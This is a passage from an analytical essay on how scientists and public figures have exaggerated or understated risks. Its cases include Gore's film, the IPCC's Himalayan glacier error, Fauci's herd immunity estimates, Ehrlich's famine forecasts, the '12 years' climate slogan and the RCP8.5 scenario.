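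The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf replied under Schmidt's post that the dramatic forecasters were exceptions. He wrote that scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule from colleagues and public attacks, and that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one. He added that when many authors must agree on a report, it drifts toward what all of them can accept. These pressures could plausibly explain why an assessment might leave out a worst case, but we can't tell from them alone how much lower the published estimates are than they should be.

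Scientists might also deliberately understate a danger to keep the public from despairing. Schmidt calls this a "reverse double ethical bind". He doubts that it is common, because scientists would have to express a hope they don't feel, believe that the truth would discourage people, and accept losing credibility if anyone found out. He thinks there is little evidence for any of this.

In *Why Isn't Everybody Panicking?*, the philosopher Desmonda Lawrence (2020) takes it as established that scientists have said less than they know, and argues that this understatement may violate a moral duty. When the harm is this large, she writes, proof will arrive too late to be useful, so scientists are ethically required to be "a little more scary". Her argument resembles the one that critics attribute to Schneider, except that hers starts from the premise of understatement. Scientists who have held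 back could meet her demand by being candid, but those who have already stated their full estimate could meet it only by describing the worst cases more vividly or by raising the estimate.

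## Al Gore and Anthony Fauci on adjusting a message for its effect

Schneider described a conflict that all scientists face, but his critics had to guess how he resolved it in his own statements. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases during the COVID-19 pandemic, each told a reporter how he had adjusted a particular message to suit his audience. Such admissions are the best evidence of intent, provided we check what the speaker admitted to. A newspaper also attributed an admission about a false date in a United Nations climate report to Murari Lal, an Indian climatologist, who denied making it.

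### Gore's "over-representation" of the danger

In the spring of 2006, Gore was promoting *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary based on the slideshow on global warming he had shown to small crowds for years. An interviewer from the environmental magazine Grist observed that the trailer advertised "the scariest movie you'll ever see", but the film was quiet and ended hopefully. Gore liked the trailer, and repeated Steven Spielberg's view that a trailer has to "grab an audience by the throat". The interviewer asked whether it was better to scare people or give them hope, and what the right mix was.

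Gore answered that it depended on the audience. He said Americans were living in "a bubble of unreality" and that people who don't think there is a problem take no interest in solutions. He therefore thought it appropriate "to have an over-representation of factual presentations on how dangerous it is", so that people would listen to the solutions and hear how hopeful the outlook was. He expected the mix to change as the country came to accept the danger.

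Gore was talking about how to divide an audience's time between the danger and the solutions. He gave no probability and specified that the presentations should be factual, so he didn't admit to stating a greater risk than he believed. This is a mild case of selective emphasis, because he proposed saying less about solutions and never mentioned hiding doubts about the science.

Even so, leaving out solutions can distort an audience's idea of the odds, because the chance of a climate disaster depends on what people do. Suppose a speaker believes the chance is 40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and thinks they are equally likely to do either. His overall estimate is 25%. People who hear him talk for ninety minutes about the first possibility and five about the second may come away thinking the chance is close to 40%. If he wanted them to believe that, he was exaggerating strategically.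 Gore's answer suggests that he didn't want to mislead his audience this way, since he wanted them to end up hearing about hope.

Before the film's wide release, the climatologist Pat Michaels was already using the remark against Gore. On Fox News he called global warming "a very real thing" that people exaggerate and offered Gore's words as proof, according to Media Matters (2006), a liberal group that monitors conservative media. The interviewer protested in Grist that the phrase was inelegant but clear in context. The film spent only its last few minutes on solutions, and both his question and Gore's answer were about the balance between the problem and solutions. Senator Kit Bond of Missouri later read the sentence to Gore at a hearing, Grist reported. Unlike Simon, who misquoted Schneider, Bond quoted the words accurately, including "factual", but he left out the interviewer's question.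 It is hard to say whether any of this made people trust Gore much less, since belief in climate change was already dividing by party.

### The 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC came much closer to stating a false probability of catastrophe in its 2007 assessment. It wrote that, if the present rate continued, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing "by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high. Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"* reprints the sentence, which expresses the chance in words rather than as a number.

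In late 2009, the glaciologist Graham Cogley looked for the origin of the 2035 date. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that he found a *New Scientist* news item about an unpublished study, and an article estimating that the glaciers could shrink to a fifth of their area by 2350. An IPCC scientist confirmed only the *New Scientist* item as a source. The magazine had attributed the 2035 date to the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, who denied giving it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?* The campaign group WWF had repeated the claim in a 2005 report, and the IPCC's authors took it from that report.

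In January 2010 David Rose alleged in the *Mail on Sunday* that Lal, who had coordinated the chapter on Asia, had used the figure even though he knew there were no solid data behind it. Rose quoted him as saying that highlighting it would "impact policy makers and politicians" and encourage them to act. Science News' *IPCC's Himalayan glacier 'mistake' not an accident* repeated the allegation. Two days later its writer, Janet Raloff, reached Lal and published his reply in *Indian climatologist disputes charges over Himalayan projection*. Lal said he had never spoken those words. He explained that none of the chapter's authors was a glaciologist, so they had trusted the WWF report, and the reviewers had then missed the mistake. Raloff wrote that she didn't know what Lal had told Rose.

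Some of the evidence favours Lal. Days before Rose's article, The Register (2010) quoted him as saying that he was no expert on glaciers and had to rely on "credible published research". He later gave Raloff the same explanation. The Mail & Guardian also noted that the date appeared in only one of the assessment's thousand-page volumes and not in the summary for policymakers. A sentence meant to frighten politicians would more likely have been in the summary.

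The most damaging evidence against Lal is a letter that Georg Kaser, an Austrian glacier expert who worked on a different chapter, said he sent him a few months before publication, urging him to withdraw the claim. Lal said he never received it. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on a sceptic's blog, reprints both statements. If Lal read such a letter and kept the date anyway, he published a forecast he had strong reason to disbelieve. It seems more likely that he was careless with a claim he sincerely accepted. He denies the confession attributed to him, so it shouldn't count for much.

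The IPCC issued a statement of regret, though its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, refused to apologize. Several of the physical science volume's lead authors, who had no part in the mistake, complained anonymously that the public and policymakers "link all three reports together", according to Oneindia's *Climate scientists blast IPCC's 'sloppy' melting Himalayan glaciers error* (2010). The loss of credibility they feared had little to do with Lal's motives, because a reader who can't tell whether an error was deliberate has reason to trust the next volume less either way.

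The error also led to better science. Glaciologists responded with a lot of new research, as one of them recalls in The Conversation. In its next assessment, the IPCC projected that the Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 if the world warmed by 1.8°C, and by 68% if it warmed by 3.7°C.

### Fauci's herd immunity figures

A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune, through infection or vaccination, that an outbreak dies out. The share needed depends on R0, the average number of people each carrier infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each carrier infects about R0 × (1 − *p*) others. The outbreak shrinks once that number drops below one, which happens when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/R0. In early data from China and Italy, R0 was about 3, so roughly two people in three had to be immune, and most experts gave a range of 60–70%.

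In December 2020, Donald McNeil of the *New York Times* noticed that Fauci's public estimates of the herd immunity threshold had been rising gradually, and called him to ask why. The Deccan Herald reprinted McNeil's article. The last column below converts each estimate into the R0 it implies under the simple formula.

| When | Fauci's threshold | Implied R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 60–70% | 2.5–3.3 |
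| About November 2020 | 70–75% | 3.3–4 |
| Mid-December 2020 | 75–85% | 4–6.7 |
| His "real range", as he described it to McNeil | 70–90% | 3.3–10 |
| Days after the article | 75–80% | 4–5 |

One of the two reasons Fauci gave McNeil for the rise was new science. Chinese researchers had found that they undercounted cases in the first wave, and gatherings where one person infected dozens could push R0 to 4, 5 or 6. The virus also seemed to be getting more transmissible. Other epidemiologists told McNeil that the early range was almost certainly too low, and two agreed the threshold could be 85% or more.

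His other reason was opinion polls. He had been saying 70–75% when only about half of Americans said they would take a vaccine. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80% and 85%. He believed the true figure might be close to 90%, but told McNeil, on the record for a national newspaper, "I'm not going to say 90 per cent," because it might discourage people.

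A herd immunity threshold describes how much immunity would stop the virus, not how likely a catastrophe is. Fauci had also adjusted it downwards, which was reassuring because a lower threshold makes the end of a pandemic look nearer. If he was at fault, his fault resembles strategic understatement, and by December he was moving his public estimate towards what he believed. Even 70–75% was within the range he thought possible, so this is a borderline case, like that of the forecaster who picks the end of her range that suits her.

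The public took Fauci's figure as an estimate of a fact about the virus, but he had raised it partly because the public's mood had changed. Someone who heard it go from 75% to 85% couldn't know whether the virus or the polls had changed, and in fact both had. Anyone who later learned how he chose the number had reason to discount the next one. The same would have been true if he had been stating the odds of a catastrophe.

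People were also using the figure to plan. At an event that month, Fauci said that efficiently vaccinating 75–80% of the population could bring life close to normal by the end of 2021 (Harvard Gazette, *Fauci says herd immunity possible by fall, 'normality' by end of 2021*, 2020). If he thought the country might need 90%, he should have told his listeners that this schedule could fail.

Fauci could have been honest about his full range of 70–90% from the start, and this needn't have discouraged people. Katherine O'Brien, the World Health Organization's director of immunization, told McNeil that the old range was too low and that "we should say we just don't know" the right one. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch added that vaccinating almost all the people at highest risk would make COVID-19 a milder disease even before transmission stopped. Fauci could have made the same point when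 he gave his range.

Some outlets called the interview a confession. KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* reported that Fauci denied deliberately moving the goalposts, described his earlier numbers as "guestimates" and settled on 75–80%. The figures were guesses, but that doesn't explain why they had followed the polls.

### Trust in Fauci and in medical scientists

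In April 2020, about eight in ten Americans told KFF, a health research and polling organization, that they trusted Fauci for reliable information on the pandemic, with little difference between the parties. Within two years, that share had fallen to about half overall and one in four among Republicans, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted by Political Wire (2026).

Many Republicans had turned against Fauci before he spoke to McNeil. In the summer of 2020, 53% of them said they didn't trust him, so at most 47% did. In April 2021, four months after the interview, 47% of Republicans were confident in his advice, and that had fallen to 36% by January 2022, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys reported by Medical Xpress (2022). Among Democrats, confidence fell from 92% to 88% over the same nine months. The pollsters asked different questions, so the 2020 and 2021 figures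 aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that trust collapsed around the time of the interview.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked the same question about medical scientists as a group. The table gives the percentages for each party, including independents who lean towards it, from *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Other Groups Declines* (Kennedy, Tyson and Funk, 2022).

| Confidence in medical scientists | Jan 2019 | Apr 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 |
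|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, "a great deal" | 32% | 31% | 26% | 15% |
| Democrats, "a great deal" | 37% | 53% | 54% | 44% |
| Republicans, little or none | 12% | 15% | 18% | 34% |
| Democrats, little or none | 13% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

Fauci gave the interview between the last two surveys. Over that year, the share with strong confidence fell 10 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans. But most Democrats who lost strong confidence still had "a fair amount", while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence nearly doubled.

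We can't attribute these changes to one remark, because the surveys were a year apart and much else happened in between. Axios' *Distrust in scientists rises among both Republicans and Democrats* (2023) points out that officials were under attack for closing businesses and for requiring masks and vaccines. Strong confidence in the military, which had no role in estimating herd immunity, also fell by 14 points, more than the 11-point drop for medical scientists. KFF found that trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration and President Biden as sources of vaccine information declined along with trust in Fauci.

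The fall had also begun earlier. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists of all kinds dropped 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, including 8 points by November 2020. That share has barely recovered. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that it was 65% in October 2025, compared with 90% for Democrats.

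Trust in health agencies also depends on who runs them. After Donald Trump returned to office, Democrats' confidence in federal vaccine information fell sharply and Republicans' rose, according to KFF's *As COVID-19 Divisions, Attacks, and Misinformation Take Their Toll*.

The interview may still have done harm. It may have confirmed the suspicions of people who already doubted Fauci, and Republicans may have heard more about it than Democrats did. Critics also rarely blame the interview alone. In *Fauci's legacy*, the columnist David Harsanyi (2026) blames the loss of public trust on a pattern of Fauci contradicting his own public statements and advice. That charge is more plausible than one about a single interview, though the same rival explanations apply to it.

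In 2026 Senator Rand Paul, one of Fauci's most persistent critics, released the private diary Fauci had kept during the pandemic, and PolitiFact compared it with his public statements. The diary records that Fauci advised closing schools in March 2020 in places where the virus was spreading, and that he complained in May that people had wrongly told Trump he opposed reopening them. These entries read more like responses to changing circumstances than evidence of a secret opinion.

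Paul then summoned Fauci before his Senate committee in July 2026, where Fauci invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and declined to answer more than 100 times. The committee voted 8–7 along party lines the following week to advance a contempt resolution (Greene, 2026, *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*).

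## Predictions of climate disaster by a fixed date

In 2010, the IPCC retracted its prediction that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035, because a glaciologist had looked into its source. Few predictions of disaster by a fixed date are checked that closely. Most circulate until the date arrives, when anyone can see whether they came true.

*Apocalypse now?* (2021), by Rode and Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University, reviews 79 forecasts that climate change would bring an apocalypse, the earliest from 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the disaster. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty, according to the university's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

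Fischbeck compares the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf, because people who have watched many forecasts fail may stop taking new ones seriously. Rode thinks the damage can spread to people who made no such forecasts. For example, a scientist might correctly project a rise in sea level, and a campaigner might announce that it will flood a city by a certain year. If the city builds a wall and stays dry, the public might blame the science for the campaigner's failed forecast.

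Rode and Fischbeck's inference that trust was lost is plausible, but they did not measure trust. They studied the wording of the forecasts and counted search results, neither of which shows whether anyone came to trust climate scientists less.

Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people did so in less than half of theirs. The forecasts that left it out had more search results, so people are more likely to come across them. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". Fame could explain part of the pattern, since a prince's forecast will get more coverage than a hydrologist's whether or not either mentions uncertainty. The percentages also imply that scientists made at least a fifth of the forecasts, so campaigners are not responsible for the whole list.

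In the study, the 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the apocalypse an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it an average of 21 years away. The university's summary concludes that it is always about 20 years away, but the data support this less well than they seem to, because the later average probably combines short deadlines with long ones. At least 37 of the 68 later forecasts had expired by the end of 2020, so their deadlines were at most about 20 years away when they were made. If those 37 averaged ten years, the other 31 would have to average 34.

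### A sample that could only fail

Rode and Fischbeck acknowledge that people observe apocalyptic forecasts only "in their failure", so any expired forecast of human extinction on their list was bound to be wrong, however careful the forecaster.

Some of the forecasts, though, were about lesser disasters that people would have survived to see. King Charles, when he was Prince of Wales, warned repeatedly of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse". Failed forecasts of this kind do count against the forecasters, and how heavily they count depends on the odds given. If 48 people each warn of a separate disaster and each gives it a 5% chance, there is about a 9% chance that none of the disasters happens. At 1% each, that chance is 62%, and at 90% each it is effectively zero. These figures are only a rough guide because climate forecasts aren't independent of one another, but they show why leaving out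 the uncertainty matters so much, since a forecaster who gave a 5% chance has little to explain when the date passes without a disaster.

Some of the dates may also have been deadlines for action. A campaigner who says we have eight years to prevent a collapse is predicting that it will then be too late to stop one, not that it will happen in year eight. Nobody can check that claim just by seeing whether a collapse has happened by the deadline. But a speaker who sets a new deadline after the first has passed, as Rode says Prince Charles did, has abandoned the first.

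The study's biggest limitation is that it leaves out ordinary forecasts. Climate scientists usually predict temperature, so their temperature forecasts are a better guide to whether they can be trusted.

### The record of climate models

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the difference was within the 95% margin of error. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. Stephen Schneider's 1971 paper with Rasool projected too little warming and had the lowest score of all, while his 1981 paper with Starley Thompson projected too much.

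A projection can be wrong because the model's physics is wrong or because the modeller assumed the wrong future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. On that test, 14 of the 17 passed.

James Hansen presented warming projections in his 1988 testimony to Congress. The scenario he called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, an error that critics including Pat Michaels emphasized in 2018. In that scenario, forcing grew 27% faster than it actually did, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, the family of gases that includes old refrigerants. Adjusting for this difference reduces the overestimate to about 21% (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the margin of error.

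Excusing errors in the emissions forecasts is fair when judging the physics, because a climate modeller can't be expected to foresee treaties and recessions. But a government that wanted to know how hot it would get needed both the emissions and the physics to be right, so the first test is more relevant to it. Ten of the 17 projections passed that test, and the misses were split almost evenly between too high and too low. Neither result suggests that modellers were inflating their projections. Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, runs the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, so he was partly evaluating his own institution's work, but the team published its data and code for anyone to check.

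The study covers only average global surface temperature. A model that predicts this accurately may still be of little use for predicting famine, war or the collapse of a state. According to Fischbeck, the trouble is the leap from a climate event to its consequences. Researchers and their defenders often reject those leaps. Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate research, dismisses the forecast of Guy McPherson, who concluded in 2002 that climate change would probably drive humans to extinction by 2030.

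### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Rode singles out Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who joined Schneider in offering a bet to Julian Simon, for describing his predictions of environmental collapse as near certain. Ehrlich's most famous forecast, made in a 1967 *New Scientist* article, was that vast famines would come "sometime between 1970 and 1985" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes the article.

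The next year, in *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) predicted that the famines would come in the 1970s. He wrote in the prologue that hundreds of millions would die "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". A revised edition, copyrighted in 1971, changed the date to the 1970s and 1980s but kept the statement about crash programs. Ehrlich remained just as certain as the deadline moved from 1985 to 1979 and then to 1989.

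Ehrlich is less certain later in the book, where he writes that the outcome will "probably" be clear within the next nine years. He offers three scenarios, including one in which nuclear fallout kills more than 100 million Americans, and calls them "just possibilities, not predictions". But he immediately adds that they show "the kinds of disasters that will occur", which suggests he was unsure which disaster would come but had little doubt that one would.

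Readers repeated the version of Ehrlich's predictions that he had presented as certain. A 1969 review in Fifth Estate, a radical Detroit newspaper, opened its account of his book with the prologue, where he had attached no conditions to them.

Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) uses totals from Our World in Data to show that Ehrlich was wrong from the start. Famines that killed more than 100,000 people each caused 29.7 million deaths in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, when the world had more than twice as many people. The comparison makes the 2010s look a little better than it should, since most of the deaths in the 1960s came from a famine in China that ended years before he wrote. But even the 1960s toll was less than a sixth of 200 million.

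In his last chapter, "What if I'm wrong?", Ehrlich defended himself in advance with a version of Pascal's wager. If he was right, population control would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would "still be better fed, better housed, and happier". This argument for caution rests on the stakes, so it would have worked at a much lower probability of disaster than the one in his prologue. But Ehrlich did not count the harm population control could do, although he had called for it "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". The geographer Danny Dorling writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) that the book influenced oppressive policies in parts of the world. A false alarm that leads a government to coerce people about having children does far more harm than one that sends people up a hill unnecessarily.

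Ehrlich never recanted. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the original book with him, called its basic message even more important than it had been forty years earlier. They regretted the scenarios as a tactical error because critics kept quoting them as failed predictions. Their complaint is fair for the scenarios, but it doesn't excuse the prologue. In 2015 Ehrlich said his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he rewrote the book, according to Daily Friend's hostile article *Rot in perdition, Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026).

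High-yield wheat and rice fed many people who might otherwise have starved, and some of Ehrlich's admirers might argue that warnings like his helped prevent the famines. But he had ruled out this defence by writing that no crash program could stop the deaths.

Ehrlich probably believed what he predicted. In 1980 he bet Simon that the price of a basket of metals would rise. It fell by more than half, and in 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07. The sum wasn't ruinous, but people rarely bet against their own beliefs. Kovarik (2026) writes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that Ehrlich thought scientists had a responsibility to speak out.

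Ehrlich's book contains advice on persuasion that Schneider would have found uncomfortable. Ehrlich told readers to warn an "extreme conservative" that overpopulation breeds communism and an "extreme liberal" that it widens the gap between rich and poor. He suggested that professors slip a "commercial" for population control into lectures on any subject, and asked schoolteachers for "subtle propaganda to the kiddies". He was emphasizing selectively, telling each audience what it was most likely to care about, but there is no sign that he gave any of them odds of disaster that he didn't believe.

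His scientific reputation survived. In 1990, the year he lost the bet, he won a MacArthur Fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology (Stanford, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). The prize was for his research on how fragmented populations survive, and his colleagues evidently judged that work separately from his predictions of famine, which people outside biology had less reason to do.

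### From an emissions pathway to "12 years"

Ehrlich wrote the unconditional version of his forecast himself, but the claim that the world had 12 years left came from other people dropping the qualifications in a carefully worded document.

In October 2018 the IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, a special report on how to limit warming to that level above pre-industrial temperatures. In model pathways that did this with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. In most pathways that kept warming below 2°C, emissions fell by about 25% by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070. The IPCC also estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate.

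The year 2030 appeared twice, as a milestone on the way to one target and as the early end of a range whose late end was 34 years away. The planet had warmed by about 1°C and was warming by roughly 0.2°C per decade. At that pace, another 12 years would add about a quarter of a degree, and reaching 1.5°C would take about 25 years. The IPCC expected the risks to be higher at 1.5°C than at 1°C, and higher again at 2°C, but it did not say that disaster would begin at any of these temperatures.

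Journalists were the first to drop the temperature target. The Guardian's 2018 article opened with a reasonable summary, saying that only a dozen years remained to keep warming to a maximum of 1.5°C. But its headline, *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018), replaced the target with a catastrophe. Someone who read only the headline couldn't know that the 12-year figure depended on choosing 1.5°C. Vox ran a similar line about having "just 12 years to limit devastating global warming".

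On 21 January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected Democratic congresswoman, said that young people feared "the world is going to end in 12 years" if nobody addressed climate change. She had turned the catastrophe into the end of the world, and her condition was vague, with no mention of a temperature or a 45% cut. The Stream's *Ocasio-Cortez's Climate Alarm Isn't Shocking* notes that she tweeted the next day that the UN "says we've got 12 years left to fix it" and linked to the Vox and Guardian articles. She seems to have trusted the headlines, much as the IPCC's authors had trusted the WWF report on glaciers.

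Ocasio-Cortez's opponents then left out the "if" when they repeated her claim. In May the Daily Wire, a conservative website, ran a headline by Amanda Prestigiacomo about her claim that the world was ending in 12 years. The headline omitted the condition, but the article's first sentence included it.

Climate scientists objected to the deadline almost immediately. Schmidt said that "all the time-limited frames are bullshit." Kate Marvel of NASA told Axios that climate change "isn't a cliff we fall off" but a slope, and that the world wouldn't end in exactly 12 years even if emissions continued as usual. Katharine Hayhoe feared that 12 years would sound like plenty of time. Andrea Dutton, who studies past climates, blamed the media for "a complete mischaracterization" of the IPCC's findings.

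Myles Allen of Oxford, one of the IPCC report's lead authors, supported the school strikes but warned the strikers against using the slogan in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019). He complained that slogan writers never made clear whether chaos would arrive in 12 years or people had 12 years to avert it, and he considered both versions misleading. Events have since borne out his point that 1.5°C is not a boundary. In 2024 the average temperature for a single year passed it for the first time. The IPCC's threshold refers to a longer average, but an abrupt change at 1.5°C would still have been obvious.

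Some people defended the date. In InsideClimate News' *What Does '12 Years to Act on Climate Change' Really Mean?*, Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at UCLA, agreed that no magical threshold separates a habitable climate from an uninhabitable one, but he found 2030 useful for showing how much the next decade's decisions matter. Ocasio-Cortez's spokesman, Corbin Trent, told Axios that "we can quibble about the phraseology" but that climate change was already harming people. Trent treated the wording as a detail, but people trying to learn the odds of a catastrophe rely mostly on that wording.

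In April Ocasio-Cortez gave a much better version, "12 years left to cut emissions in half", which the Washington Free Beacon reprinted. In May she wrote that a person would need "the social intelligence of a sea sponge" to take talk of the world ending literally. The Daily Caller News Foundation accused her of changing her position, noting that in April she had told people who joked about the 12 years that their grandchildren wouldn't laugh.

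She may have been consistent, meaning the end of the world as hyperbole and the deadline in earnest. Hyperbole doesn't deceive people who recognize it, but not everyone did, and the deadline was itself a mistake. At least five Democratic presidential candidates used the 12-year line, and the Associated Press reported that there was "no scientific consensus" behind it, according to The Washington Times (2019). I can't be certain what she believed, and neither could her critics, but the record fits a careless, sincere speaker at least as well as a strategic one.

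The slogan's deadline, 2030, is still about three years away. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) reported a warning that sceptics would use the date against climate science as it approached with the world more or less intact.

### How critics use expired predictions

Ehrlich's death in March 2026 brought his forecasts back into the news. *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* (Moss, 2026) contrasted them with the ultra-low birth rates that now worry governments from Singapore to Europe. The Washington Examiner linked his failure to environmentalism more broadly, and described the movement's central belief as the idea that humans are bad.

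Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world" and that the predictions of the UN and many others had been wrong. He cited a 1982 prediction by the head of the UN's environment programme that there would be a global catastrophe by 2000, and a 1989 statement by another UN official that global warming could wipe out entire nations within a decade.

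The first criticism is fair. Mostafa Tolba did warn of devastation as irreversible as a nuclear holocaust by the turn of the century if governments kept to their policies, although he was talking about the environment in general. In the second, Trump repeats the mistake made with "12 years" by treating a deadline for action as the date of the flooding. The Associated Press reported in 1989 that Noel Brown said rising seas could obliterate nations if the world failed to reverse the warming trend by 2000.

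Neither the two failed warnings nor Rode and Fischbeck's 48 can show that all the predictions were wrong, and many, including temperature projections, were right. Trump's speech is also poor evidence that failed predictions destroy trust. He already rejected climate policy and found the failed predictions useful, but his speech doesn't show whether they changed the mind of anyone who had believed the scientists.

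Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a large investor in clean energy, published the memo *Three tough truths about climate* on 28 October 2025, before the UN climate conference in Brazil. In it he rejected a "doomsday view" in which warming devastates civilization within decades. He expected serious harm, especially in the poorest countries, but not the end of humanity. His main objection was that the doomsday view made campaigners focus too much on near-term emissions targets, which drew money away from health, farming and other things that would do more for people in a warmer world.

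Several climate researchers disputed Gates's priorities without defending predictions of doomsday. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania told CNN that Gates had it backwards, because nothing threatens developing countries more than the climate crisis. Kristie Ebi of the University of Washington agreed that the UN talks should focus on human health and well-being, but thought Gates was assuming that the rest of the world would stay the same while clean technology spread. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton predicted that opponents of climate action would misuse Gates's memo.

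Trump proved him right within about a day by announcing on social media that he had won the war on the "Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had finally admitted to being completely wrong. Trump left out everything Gates had written about how serious climate change is, and Gates rejected his reading.

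## The RCP8.5 emissions scenario presented as the expected future

In May 2026, about half a year after he said that Gates had admitted to being wrong, Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections, known as RCP8.5, were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the IPCC did not create RCP8.5 and had made no such admission.

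RCP8.5 is a detailed scenario of how much greenhouse gas people might emit over this century. Unlike Ehrlich's famines or the 12-year slogan, it has no deadline that has passed or soon will. Its creators never predicted that it would come true, but for years many scientists, officials and journalists treated it as the expected future, which made the worst outcomes look more probable than they were.

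### What RCP8.5 assumes

Nobody can forecast the birth rates, inventions and elections that will determine emissions in 2080, so climate researchers ask what would happen if the future took a particular course. One group of modellers assumes a population, an income level and a set of technologies, and calculates the resulting emissions. Climate modellers turn those emissions into temperatures, and other researchers use the temperatures to estimate damage to harvests, coasts or health.

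Modellers have produced thousands of emissions scenarios, too many to run through a full climate model. Around 2011 they settled on four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, to represent the range. Each is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP2.6 requires drastic cuts in emissions, RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 require moderate cuts, and RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy.

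Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, describe a crowded and fairly poor world. Its population reaches 12 billion by 2100, and energy efficiency improves by 0.5% a year, half the historical rate. Clean technology stays expensive. Demand for energy almost triples, coal use rises almost tenfold, and yearly greenhouse gas emissions reach three times their level in 2000. (Later papers usually give a fivefold rise in coal, presumably because they count from a later year, when the world was already burning much more of it.)

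Riahi and his colleagues wrote that RCP8.5's emissions were high even compared with other scenarios that assumed no climate policy. They were at roughly the 90th percentile of that group, so about one no-policy scenario in ten had higher emissions. Riahi and his colleagues gave no probability for RCP8.5, and the percentile doesn't mean it had a 10% chance of happening. Modellers publish scenarios to explore possibilities, and if ten teams had each published a version of the same coal-heavy story, the percentile would have changed without the story becoming any likelier. The ranking also left out every future in which governments adopt climate policies.

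### How the worst case became "business as usual"

The confusion comes from a label in RCP8.5's founding paper, where Riahi and colleagues call it "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Energy modellers use "business as usual" for any of the many possible futures without new climate policy, but most other people take it to mean what will happen if we carry on as we are. Shortening the label to "the business as usual scenario" therefore presented an extreme case as the expected one.

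The choice of four pathways made it easy to present RCP8.5 as the expected future. A biologist or economist comparing a future with climate policy to one without it had only RCP8.5 for the no-policy case. Hausfather, Peters and Forster note in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the literature contained many other no-policy scenarios, some with total emissions as low as RCP4.5's. They partly blame the mislabelling of RCP8.5 on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

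The label then spread through research on the effects of warming. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 paper on coral reefs, lists three pathways with emissions cuts and a "business-as-usual" one, RCP8.5. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a 2021 study of South Korea, describes RCP8.5 as what happens "if the current carbon dioxide emissions continue". That is wrong, because emissions in RCP8.5 keep growing for most of the century. The study then compares damage under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 to show what climate policy could achieve. If the world was never heading for RCP8.5, this comparison credits policy with preventing damage that was unlikely anyway.

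Official assessments added to the confusion. In 2013 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5, with a "likely" range of 3.2–5.4°C. "Likely" described how the climate would respond to those emissions, not whether people would release them, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that warming of 3.2–5.4°C was likely. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a research centre in British Columbia, found that RCP8.5 was widely called "business as usual" in scientific and popular writing, and policymakers used the label too.

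### The dispute of 2020

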